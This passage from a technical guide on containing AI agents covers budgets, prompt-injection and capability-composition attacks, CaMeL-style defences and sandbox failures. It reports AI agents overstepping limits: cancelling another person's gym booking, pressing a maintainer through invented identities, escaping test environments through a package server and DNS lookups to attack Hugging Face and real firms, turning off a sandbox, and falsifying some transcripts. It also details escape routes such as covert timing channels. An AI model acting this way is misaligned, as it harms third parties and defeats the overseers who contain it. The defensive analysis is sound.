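| B reserves 12, and the connection fails | 25 | 17.4 | 13 | 25 | 12 | 7.6 |
| C tries to reserve 30 and is refused | 25 | 17.4 | 13 | 25 | 12 | 7.6 |
| C spends 10, finishes and returns 15 | 40 | 17.4 | 13 | 0 | 12 | 17.6 |

Every row adds up to 100. C could use only what the parent had given it, so it could not draw on the parent's 25 for its oversized request. The parent could have granted C more from its own share.

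An early version of *Concordat* (2026), a framework for building agents, broke this arithmetic by accepting negative amounts, so a parent that gave a child −50 tokens gained 50. The next version fixed this. *Concordat* also forbids a child from having an unlimited budget for anything that is limited for its parent.

B's 12,000 tokens stay reserved because nobody knows whether the vendor ran the call. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows what can go wrong if a timeout releases the reservation. In its example, a user authorises two payments, and the coordinator assigns one to each of two workers. The second worker makes its payment. The first sends its own, but the reply gets lost, so the coordinator assumes that the first worker has failed and reassigns its payment to the second. The second worker pays again, and then the first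 worker's original payment goes through. The workers have made three payments with permission for two, although every allocation followed the rule. Zhu and Wang keep the amount reserved until trustworthy evidence shows what happened, or write it off permanently. Zhang's Agent libOS charges the maximum when the outcome stays unclear, unless there is a better measurement.

An agent must also not be able to get a new budget by failing and restarting. In *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), each part of a task gets its budget once, and restarting or renaming an agent does not renew it. The operator sets aside a recovery fund at the start, which all parts of the task share and can use to resume interrupted work. Every model call is charged to a named account, including calls that plan a recovery or manage other agents. Tool calls that use no tokens have separate limits on their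 number, duration and output size.

### When a shared service does the work

An agent can stay within all these budgets and still exhaust a resource that other programs need. On Linux, the memory and processor time that a service uses to answer an agent normally count against the service, not the agent. A one-line query that makes a database search millions of records could therefore leave the database with no memory to serve other programs.

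The model itself usually runs on a shared server. The attacks by Zhou and colleagues raised energy use by 100 to 560 times, and their conversations filled 35–74% of the GPU memory that the server uses to keep track of ongoing text. Other customers' requests would have to compete for the rest.

A service should generally charge the resources it uses to the principal that made the request. In seL4, a client can lend a service the processor time for its own request, but few services on Linux work this way. A service can instead identify each client by its connection, reserve the query's estimated usage from that client's budget and stop the query when the reservation runs out. It could also start a separate worker for each client inside the client's control group, so that the kernel charges memory and processor time to the right client. A limit on the number of requests is weaker, because one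 query may use thousands of times as many resources as another.

A sub-agent's requests should count against its own limits and those of every agent above it, as in Agent libOS, so that an agent can't escape its limits by spreading requests over many children. The supervisor also needs capacity that no agent can use. Otherwise, an agent could exhaust a service that the supervisor relies on to stop that agent.

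Charging the requester still lets an attacker spend someone else's money. If a stranger's bug report leads the coding agent to waste two million tokens, the developer pays for them. If the project starts an agent for every new report, the stranger gets a new budget by filing another one. Such a project needs a daily limit across all reports, and probably a smaller one for each person who files them.

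### The attention of the people who approve requests

Approval prompts use up a person's attention, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command less often after seeing many prompts. An attacker who controls an agent could therefore send a long series of harmless requests before the harmful one. In *Concordat*, only the approver can decide on a request, so the agent cannot approve its own requests, but it can still ask repeatedly.

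An operator can also limit the number of permission prompts. For the bug fix, the agent and all its sub-agents might share five prompts, and the runtime would refuse, without asking again, any request the developer had already rejected. When the prompts ran out, further requests would fail, and the agent would have to finish with the rights it had or stop and explain what it still needed. A hijacked agent could use up the five prompts to block legitimate requests, but the developer would notice a stalled task more easily than one bad approval among fifty. Five is a guess, and an operator could adjust it by checking how many prompts past bug fixes needed.

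## Attacks that use only what was granted

An agent can do harm without exceeding any grant or budget, because an attacker can use the same rights that a legitimate bug fix needs. This is true even when the gateway and proxy work correctly, the manifest fits the task, and the developer makes no careless approvals.

### A hostile bug report

Suppose the repository shop/checkout is private, but customers can report bugs through a public tracker. In issue 412, a stranger describes a real fault and then adds instructions for the agent. The agent follows them as if the developer had written them. The outcome depends on what the stranger asks for.

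| What the injected text asks for | Result under the bug fix's manifest | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send the developer's login keys | Fails | The keys are outside the virtual machine |
| Upload the source code to an outside address | Fails | The machine has no route to that address |
| Push to the main branch | Fails | The gateway pushes only to fix-412 |
| Open twenty pull requests | One succeeds | The budget is one |
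| Install a malicious package | Fails if the operator fixed the package list at launch | The agent can edit the project's own list |
| Skip payment when an order contains a certain code | Succeeds as a proposed change | Editing the checkout code is the task |
| Delete the test that would catch this | Succeeds as a proposed change | The agent may write anywhere in its copy |
| Describe the change as a routine clean-up | Succeeds | The description is free text |

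The harmful edits that succeed then end up in the pull request, where a colleague has to notice them. ToolFence fixes arguments in advance, which protects the branch name but not the patch, because the developer wants the agent to write the patch.

Pushing a branch can also cause other programs to run. Many projects run automatic checks on every new branch, following instructions in a file in the repository. If the checking system holds a cloud key, an agent that edits this file can use the key without holding it, much as it could after the careless grant to the test runner. The operator can have the gateway refuse any push that changes the file, but this is not enough because the checks also run the project's code, which the agent can edit. The operator can therefore also run the checks on agents' branches without credentials.

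### Harmless rights that combine

The manifest lets the agent read issue 412 but not reply to it. Suppose the team then lets the agent comment on that issue so that customers hear when a fix is ready. The agent can now read private code, read a stranger's text, and write where the stranger can see it. The stranger asks it to "confirm the cause" by pasting the file that calculates discounts, and the agent does so. A reviewer who checked the manifest one entry at a time would probably have approved every entry.

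This attack needs all three rights. An agent without access to private data has nothing to leak. A stranger can't steer an agent that never reads the stranger's text, though the agent could still leak something by mistake. Without the right to comment, the agent can't send the file to the stranger.

Zhao and colleagues call this a capability-composition attack, in which the attacker follows the rules of each interface but combines several permitted interfaces to produce an effect that nobody intended. Real attacks often have this form. Christodorescu and colleagues find that most of the eleven attacks they review violate secure information flow, and fewer than half violate least privilege. They chose the cases to show a variety of weaknesses, so the counts don't measure how common each weakness is, but they suggest that trimming rights one at a time would miss many attacks.

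Dividing the rights among sub-agents doesn't help if the sub-agents can talk to each other. One that reads the discount file can send the file's contents to another that writes the comment, so the operator has to consider what the sub-agents can do together. A simple solution in this case is to replace the free-text comment with a tool that posts only a preset notice that a fix is ready.

### Cancelling somebody else's booking

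A grant can name the right operation without limiting whose property it may affect. Andrew Bird, who heads AI at an Australian firm, used the OpenClaw assistant to book gym classes that filled up quickly. The assistant was running on Claude Opus 4.6, according to Willison (2026). The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) reports that the agent found the gym's software would accept bookings well before they were due to open.

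Bird was fourth on the waiting list for one class and asked the agent whether he could move up. The agent tested whether it could cancel another member's place, and in doing so removed the person at the top of the list. It told Bird he was now third. When he ordered it to undo the change, it replied, "bad news — I can't add them back," according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*.

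The story rests mainly on Bird's account and the agent's messages. Engadget got no response from Anthropic or the developer of the booking software.

Nobody had injected text, and the agent had not broken out of anything. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, classifies the case as a failure of authorisation rather than containment. The agent's permissions specified which functions of the booking service it could call, but not whose reservations it could change. CoSAI concludes that no isolation boundary would have stopped it, which is true of a boundary that controls only which services and functions an agent can reach. But a gateway tool that could cancel only Bird's own reservations would have prevented the harm.

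The booking service was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. It let a customer name any reservation, then used its own authority over all reservations to act on the request. A safer service would give each customer an unguessable reference for their own booking and require it to cancel. Bird could not repair the gym's software, but an operator in his position can have the gateway record which reservations the agent makes and refuse to change any others. CoSAI recommends tying every action to a principal, an action, a resource and a condition.

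The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) advises using agents only for low-risk tasks and reviewing actions that may affect other users. The second recommendation is more useful here, because booking a gym class would have looked low-risk.

A coding agent could make the same mistake if its tests used a database that other developers share. The right to run tests would then include the right to delete colleagues' records. The launcher should give each task its own database, or at least limit deletion to records that the task created.

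### Effects that pass through people

An agent's authority includes what it can persuade people to do. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

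In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, then used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse in cyberattacks. No agent escaped its sandbox. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says the outcome in several cases depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

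If each run used one model, the unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 came from nine of its 43 runs. This is not a reliable estimate of how often such behaviour would happen in ordinary use. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI also cannot tell how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. The incident does show that agents can behave this way without anyone asking them to.

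The earlier calculation of what an agent can reach assumes that every untrusted program may do anything. Making the same assumption about people would be useless, because the colleague who reviews the pull request can change the main branch, and the calculation would show that the agent can change it too. The operator instead relies on the colleague to reject bad code, just as the operator relies on the upload program to use its cloud key in only one way. But nobody can inspect a colleague's judgement in advance, and an agent that can send unlimited messages can keep trying to change the colleague's mind.

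The bug fix's manifest already limits this, because it lets the agent open one pull request but not create accounts or post comments. The gateway can also mark the pull request as an agent's work, and the project can count only approvals from known colleagues. The pull request's description may still mislead a reader or contain instructions for an AI reviewer. One agent in AISI's tests tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might follow them.

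### Labelling data and checking where it goes

A capability check determines whether an agent may comment on an issue. Information-flow control also checks whether the agent may post this particular text there. The enforcement layer labels data, copies those labels to anything computed from it, and checks the labels before the data leaves.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, use a simple set of labels, with U for untrusted data and S for secret data. A value can have either label, both or neither. If a program computes a result f(x, y) from two values, then

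label(f(x, y)) = label(x) ∪ label(y)

where ∪ means that the result gets every label that either value had. The stranger's report has the label {U} and the private discount file has {S}, so a comment based on both has {U, S}. A public issue may accept {U} but not S, and the enforcement layer would refuse the comment.

Labelling is difficult with language models because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input influenced its output. The output therefore has to take the labels of everything in the model's context. Once the coding agent has read one secret file and one report from a stranger, everything it writes is labelled both secret and untrusted, and a strict policy would block almost any outgoing message. Practical systems need a way to approve exceptions, a way to keep untrusted text out of some conversations, or both.

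Zhang's Agent libOS has a rule for approving exceptions. In addition to the six conditions for admitting an action, outgoing data must satisfy

flow(p, r, x, s) = (sources(x) = V) ∧ (labels(V) = ℓ) ∧ (clear(s, ℓ) ∨ consume(release(p, x, s, V, ℓ))) ∧ (integrity(ℓ) ≥ minIntegrity(r))

Here process p makes request r to send data x to destination s, and ∨ means "or". Suppose the coding agent wants to post a comment that contains a line from the discount file.

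- **Sources.** The runtime, not the model, works out which versions of which files and messages the comment came from. In this case V contains the discount file and issue 412.
- **Labels.** The runtime combines the labels of those sources into ℓ. The comment is confidential because of the file and has low integrity because a stranger influenced it.
- **Clearance or release.** The operator's register of destinations does not clear the public issue for confidential data. The developer can still approve a release, but it covers only this text, this destination and these sources, and sending the comment uses it up. The file itself stays confidential.
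- **Integrity.** Each kind of request sets a minimum integrity for the data it uses. Approving a release does not raise the comment's integrity, so the developer can let text out without also making it trustworthy enough to, say, choose the recipient of a payment.

Messages between agents keep their labels, so the agent cannot remove a label by passing the discount file through a sub-agent. The rule does not control what a permitted recipient does with the data. It also works only if somebody has labelled the discount file as confidential.

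In Zhang's tests of the full runtime, all 33 tasks succeeded and passed their safety checks, with no unauthorised effects and no false denials out of 119 in each case. All 12 runs of standard workflows with a real model were safe and completed their tasks. Zhang presents the figures as describing the tested set-up rather than as general rates. They also cover the whole runtime, so they don't show how much the flow rule contributed.

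### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with a task that involves finding Bob's email address in a team's messages and telling him about a meeting at three o'clock:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen any of the team's messages.
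2. An interpreter runs the program. It fetches the messages and stores them in a variable that the privileged model never reads.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an email address.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its sources and with who may read it. Before sending the email, it runs a policy function that examines these labels and allows or refuses the call.

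An attacker who plants text in the messages cannot add a step, because the program already exists. But the attacker may be able to make the quarantined model return the wrong address, and then only the policy in step 4 can stop the email. CaMeL calls the labels "capabilities", although they describe data and do not themselves grant the right to use a resource.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that this protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. The researchers asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One sub-agent read the applicants' details from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the details to an outside address. The coordinator's program pasted the summary, including the planted text, into its instructions for a second sub-agent. That sub-agent's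 privileged model treated the whole message as a user's request and added a step that emailed the details to the outside address.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and such data must be passed in variables that the receiving agent's privileged model cannot read. They compared the designs on 949 attacked tasks per model, adapted from AgentDojo.

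| Model | Attacks that succeed with no CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

Nearly all the average improvement comes from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the benchmark cannot show whether CaMeL helps it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because attacks that adapt to their target have succeeded against every leading model in another large test. Every attack that got past CaMeL in individual agents did so by crossing from one agent to another, which is good evidence that multi-CaMeL addresses the right weakness.

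### How much usefulness CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) is more favourable to CaMeL than later tests are.

One summary of CaMeL's results on AgentDojo reports that it stopped nearly all attacks at comparable task performance, but *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a much larger loss in task performance. *SecureClaw* reran CaMeL's released code and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The SecureClaw system, which lets the model keep choosing its next step after each result, completed 59. The developers of this competing system ran the comparison and had to adapt CaMeL's code to their set-up, so the results may understate what CaMeL can do.

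The policy checks account for part of the loss. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Garby and colleagues found that turning them on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their experiments without these policies, so the losses they measured come only from separating the plan from the data. On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark for teams of agents, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest.

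The loss also depends on whether the agent can plan the task before reading anything. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tests summarising a web page, which can be planned this way. CaMeL-style isolation stopped all 210 attempts to leak a secret, and 9 of 10 summaries of harmless pages were still useful. Operating a computer through its screen is much harder to plan, because each click depends on what the screen shows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write plans with many branches for what might appear. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, their agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

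Fixing a bug is probably closer to the second case, since the agent has to read the code before it knows which files to change. A privileged model could still plan the outer steps. Its program might have a quarantined model draft a patch, run the tests and repeat up to ten times before opening the pull request. FIDES, a related design, hides untrusted results from the planning model and has it plan one action at a time, so the model doesn't have to write the whole program in advance.

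### What labels and fixed plans miss

CaMeL's interpreter can fail to track a secret. Garby and colleagues give an example based on a classic problem in information-flow control. Suppose a program starts with two public variables, both true. If a customer's balance is above a threshold, the program sets the first variable to false. If the first variable is still true, it sets the second to false. It then sends an email only if the second variable is still true.

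When the balance is high, the program never changes the second variable, so CaMeL never labels it secret. The variable's value still reveals that the balance is high, and the email goes out. An outside attacker would find this leak hard to exploit, because CaMeL's privileged model writes the program without reading untrusted text. The leak matters more to an operator who doesn't trust the privileged model either.

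Garby and colleagues built an agent on a small programming language and used a proof checker to prove that the language tracks labels correctly. On the banking tasks, the agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as a version of CaMeL without policy checks. The proof still allows a program to leak some information by whether it finishes, which is one of several covert channels that labels do not close.

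CaMeL's policies also examine one tool call at a time, while the program is running. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check of the whole program before it starts. It translates the program into a diagram of its possible steps, and a model checker searches the diagram for any path that breaks a rule. For the bug fix, a rule might forbid commenting on a public issue after reading a confidential file. If the checker finds a forbidden path, the privileged model receives a description of it and can revise the program before any tool runs. Because the diagram simplifies loops, the checker may reject some safe programs.

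An attacker may be able to choose which of the steps already in a plan the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Their plans included a routine step for closing cookie notices. When they disguised an advertisement as one of these notices, the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. In the bug fix, a plan might include a branch that edits the payment code if the bug report names that code as the cause. The stranger who writes the report can then decide whether the agent takes that branch.

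Labels also don't show whether permitted data is correct. The patch for issue 412 has to depend on the stranger's report, so it will always carry the untrusted label. The gateway can use that label to require a colleague's review, but it cannot distinguish a correct discount calculation from one with a hidden exception.

CaMeL's separation of the plan from the data would probably not have prevented the gym cancellation. The request came from Bird, and no planted text influenced the agent, so a privileged model could have written the cancellation into its plan. A policy on the cancellation tool could have stopped it by requiring every reservation number to come from Bird's own bookings, but someone would have had to think of that rule beforehand.

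## Failures of the enforcement layer and undeclared channels

The limit on what an agent can reach is guaranteed only if no program can forge a reference, the enforcement layer checks every action, the trusted computing base works correctly, and no channel exists beyond the declared ones. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside organisations from test environments where at least one of these conditions failed.

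### Flaws in the trusted computing base

Code that runs in the processor's privileged mode can do anything with the machine, so one exploitable bug there can defeat every check that depends on that code. Heiser estimates that the Linux kernel, which runs in this mode, contains tens of thousands of bugs, though only some of them would help an attacker.

Linux runs its file systems, network code and device drivers in privileged mode, so an attacker who takes over any of them controls the whole system. On a microkernel these are ordinary programs, and an attacker who takes over the file server gets only the file server's capabilities. In a 2018 study, Heiser and his colleagues judged that a microkernel design would have eliminated 29% of the known Linux compromises rated critical and reduced the severity of another 55% to below critical. The other 16% would have stayed critical.

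The people who made these judgements develop a microkernel, and they counted flaws rather than attacks. A flaw that is no longer critical can still do harm. An attacker who takes over the proxy that holds the coding agent's secrets gets those secrets, however small the kernel is.

Much of the trusted computing base for a coding agent lies above the kernel. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a flaw in runc, the program that starts containers for many agent sandboxes. When runc started a container, it left one of the host's directories open, and a specially built container could use that directory to reach the host's disk. The open directory was an undeclared grant of capability. Developers have since fixed the flaw.

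The agents' own software also has flaws. At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a contest that pays for working attacks, entrants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that only changed what the model wrote or that needed a mode without permission checks, so the winning entries had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use. According to Rashidi, capable frontier models could find and exploit the known kinds of weakness that SandboxEscapeBench plants in containers.

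### Checks that come too late or miss the action

Suppose a file tool checks that a path lies inside the repository and then opens the file. If another program replaces the file with a link to the developer's keys between those two steps, the tool opens the keys. A capability avoids this race between check and use because the program checks and uses the same open file, so later changes to the name make no difference. Sandlock's supervisor avoids the same race for network addresses.

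Claude Code has had two flaws of roughly this kind, both now fixed. When a user opens an unfamiliar project, the program asks whether to trust it. In early versions, the project's code could run before the user answered. In later versions, a malicious repository could send out data, including API keys, before the user confirmed, so even a user who meant to answer "no" could have lost the keys. Starting the agent with no authority would have limited the damage, because code that ran too early couldn't have taken keys that nobody had granted yet.

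Other checks fail because they recognise only some forms of an action. Many operators give their agents a list of forbidden commands, but a program usually has more than one name, and other programs can often do the same job. Rashidi reports on ShellSieve, a system in which a language model proposes ways around such lists and tries them in a sandbox. In tests of 1,709 lists from GitHub, between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

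CoSAI describes a case in which Claude Code ran a forbidden program through a different path. When the sandbox blocked that path, the agent turned the sandbox off. The agent had permission to change its own restrictions, so a longer denylist would not have helped.

CoSAI also describes tests of nine frontier models against a sandbox that combined several Linux protections. The sandbox's filter identified system calls by number without checking which of two numbering schemes a program was using. The kernel's documentation has included a warning about this mistake for a decade, and models found the gap without being told about it. The sandbox allowed a network connection only to the model's own service, and they then used that service's built-in web search to reach other sites.

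The bug fix's manifest allows messages to one named model, so it could have the same weakness. The proxy would have to read each request to the vendor and refuse any that turns on web access.

"Read-only" web access is also hard to enforce. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026), OpenAI's agents began posting messages on a public wiki in May, although their environment was supposed to give them read-only internet access. What a request does depends on the receiving site, so an operator cannot be sure from a request's type that it only reads.

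### The package server in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off some of the safeguards that its products use. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran in isolated containers without direct internet access. But they could install software from Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran inside its research network, and Artifactory could fetch things from the internet.

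The agents had been misusing this server since the spring:

1. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not get. It left a note on Artifactory asking other agents to upload the file. This required no break-in, because OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential.
2. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw that made Artifactory request outside addresses for them.
3. On 26 June, agents obtained administrator credentials. A monitoring alert the next day led staff to the activity, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
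4. The server failed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable functions. Testing resumed on 7 July.
5. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again, through a different flaw that nobody had known about.

The agents also set up a new message board by writing messages as directory names, which required only the permissions for installing packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff at the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Agents used flaws in its systems and credentials its users had exposed online to run code on 41 of its production workers and download four private code repositories.

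Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find solutions online, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and did not check OpenAI's report, so neither explanation is certain.

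All four premises failed. Agents sent Artifactory a forged token and got back a valid one with administrator rights. OpenAI's network controls blocked connections from the agents' machines but did not stop Artifactory from making connections for them. Artifactory was part of the trusted computing base because OpenAI relied on it to do nothing except supply packages, and it had unknown flaws. The message board was an undeclared channel.

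One agent's escape is an especially clear example of the second failure. On 9 July, the agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. The network controls blocked that attempt, but the agent then got out through Artifactory.

Starting the agents with no authority would not have prevented the incident by itself, because they already started without internet access and their access to Artifactory was in effect an explicit grant. But a capability graph that treated Artifactory as untrusted would have shown an arrow from it to the internet. The package mirror in the earlier worked example was safe because it only stored and returned data.

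A narrower grant would probably have worked. Each task could have had its own read-only copy of the packages it needed, on a server with no route out. An agent that took over such a server would have gained little and found no other agents there. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this environment and now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines. It says technical controls block that code from reaching the internet, either directly or through other services.

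The agents also interfered with the record of what they did. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated showed a false command in some places, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records. An operator can avoid the problem by having the enforcement layer record the actions it receives in a log the agent cannot reach.

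### A connection nobody meant to leave open

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's network. They had internet access, despite a prompt stating otherwise, because Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the environment, had misunderstood each other.

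In four runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and gained access to several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on Python's public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the last run, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

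Containment depends on the enforcement layer checking every action, but here nothing checked connections to the internet. The only barrier was a sentence in the prompt, which did harm because the models took it as evidence that the real systems were simulated. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.

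The false statement doesn't fully explain the incidents, because Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and carried on. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, but it trained the models and so has an interest in that conclusion. It has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

Starting the models with no authority would very likely have prevented these attacks, because the test machines would have had no route to the internet until somebody added one. A misunderstanding would then usually have left the models with too little access, and people would have noticed the test failing. Instead, Anthropic did not find the earliest incident, which dates from April, until late July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the attacks either. Explicit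 grants would not have helped if somebody had deliberately added the route because they believed the test needed it.

### The name lookups of 20 September

Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reports that OpenAI improved its test security after the attack on Hugging Face, but that the improvements were not enough. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run on 20 September had to identify the writer of a blog post from a set of clues. It could search a stored copy of the web but was supposed to have no access to the live internet.

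When its searches failed, the agent tried to contact a public chatbot, but the web proxy blocked the request. The agent then found that the environment's name resolver, the service that turns site names into addresses, could reach the internet. It used name lookups to send a test question to a chatbot and got an answer. It sent 18 more questions the same way, of which 14 contained clues from the task and four asked for ways to reach the web.

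The premise that no undeclared channel existed was false. OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the training run was safe, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, monitoring raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

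OpenAI later found other cases in which agents had reached outside services through name lookups. Monitoring had rated some of them as less serious than they were. In some cases, OpenAI had concluded that an attempt failed because the agent didn't get the information it wanted, even though its requests had left the environment. This is the wrong test for containment, because a request can carry a secret out even if no reply comes back.

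Starting the agent with no authority would have prevented this incident if OpenAI had treated access to the resolver as a capability that had to be granted. An agent that works from a stored copy of the web doesn't need to look up public names, so nobody would have had a reason to grant that access. OpenAI now allows lookups only for listed domains and record types, and has added blocking controls at two independent layers, either of which should be enough on its own. An agent could still hide a little data in the permitted lookups, but only the operators of the listed domains and the servers in between would receive it.

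### Signals through shared hardware

On Artifactory, agents noticed one another because everyone's downloads left traces in a shared cache. Processors also have caches, which are small, fast memories for recently used data, and programs on the same processor usually share some of them. One program can signal to another by reading enough of its own data to push the other's data out of the cache. The second program then times rereading its own data, and interprets a slow read as 1 and a fast read as 0.

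Capability checks do not catch timing channels. Each program uses only memory for which it holds a capability, so the kernel has nothing to refuse. The information leaks through how long a permitted action takes, which the capability graph does not show.

Even a slow channel can matter. If two programs pass one bit every 10 ms, they pass 100 bits a second, and a 256-bit key takes less than three seconds. In the bug fix's two hours they could pass

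7,200 s × 100 bits/s = 720,000 bits = 90 kB

which might be all the source code of a small project. The rate of 100 bits is only an illustration, since real rates depend on the processor and on what else is running.

A covert channel needs a receiver. If the bug-fixing agent's virtual machine is the only untrusted one on the computer, nothing else there can receive the agent's signals. In a shared data centre, another customer's virtual machine could receive them. The agent could also use the cache to gather information itself. If the proxy that holds the code-hosting token runs on the same processor, the agent might learn something about the token from the traces the proxy leaves in the cache. This is called a side channel, and it works without the proxy's cooperation. Running the proxy on a separate computer removes the shared cache.

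*Time protection* (2019) argues that operating systems should prevent such leaks as routinely as they stop programs from reading each other's memory. It presents a design for seL4 and tests it on x86 and Arm processors. To provide time protection, an operating system can divide hardware that programs use simultaneously, for example by giving each program its own part of a large cache. It can also reset hardware that programs use in turn, by clearing the small caches whenever it switches programs. Clearing a cache takes longer after some programs than after others, which itself leaks information, so the kernel also has to make every switch take the same amount of time.

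All of this slows programs down. Each has less cache and starts its turn with part of it empty. Switching between programs also takes time. If each switch takes 0.1 ms, for example, programs with 10 ms turns lose about 1% of the processor's time, and programs with 1 ms turns lose about 9%. Heiser's network driver, which must run every 10 µs, could not work with such slow switches.

Time protection also conflicts with lending out a critical program's spare processor time, because the recipient can measure how much time the critical program used. To close this channel, the kernel has to give each program fixed turns and leave the processor idle when a program finishes early.

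Some leaks remain even then. The kernel can divide or reset only the parts of the processor that the hardware lets it control, and programs on different cores may still slow each other down by competing for main memory. An operator who needs strong protection against these leaks should put secrets and untrusted agents on separate hardware.

### Remedies and what they leave open

| Failure | Remedy | What remains |
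|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the kernel or container software | Install fixes promptly, and put a virtual machine around the container | Unknown flaws in the virtual machine software and the processor |
| A race between check and use | Open the resource once, then check and use that same reference | Outside services whose state the operator cannot hold still |
| An action that the check does not recognise | Allow only listed actions, and keep the settings out of the agent's reach | Harmful uses of the listed actions |
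| A granted service with wider rights than the agent | Give each task its own copy of the service, with no route out | Whatever that service needs for its own job |
| A route left open by mistake | Start with no network, and check this before the run | A route that somebody grants on purpose but wrongly |
| Name lookups that reach outside | Remove the resolver, or allow only listed names | A small amount of data in the permitted lookups |
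| Timing signals | Use separate hardware, or time protection | Shared parts that the kernel cannot divide, and the timing of permitted messages |

Installing security fixes promptly matters because agents exploit known flaws as well as new ones. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents looked up a published attack on a recent Linux kernel flaw, adapted it and took control of the machine running one of Artifactory's containers. A patched kernel would have stopped that step.

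In light of these cases, the bug-fixing agent's set-up needs three changes. Its virtual machine should have no name resolver. The proxy and gateway should run on another computer. The package mirror should have no internet connection while the agent can reach it, so a separate program has to fill it beforehand.

None of these changes would appear in the agent's manifest, which lists the services the agent may use but not what those services can do. The operator should therefore also write a short manifest for each service. The mirror's manifest would let it read its stored packages and answer requests from one virtual machine.

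## Testing a deployment and reading published results

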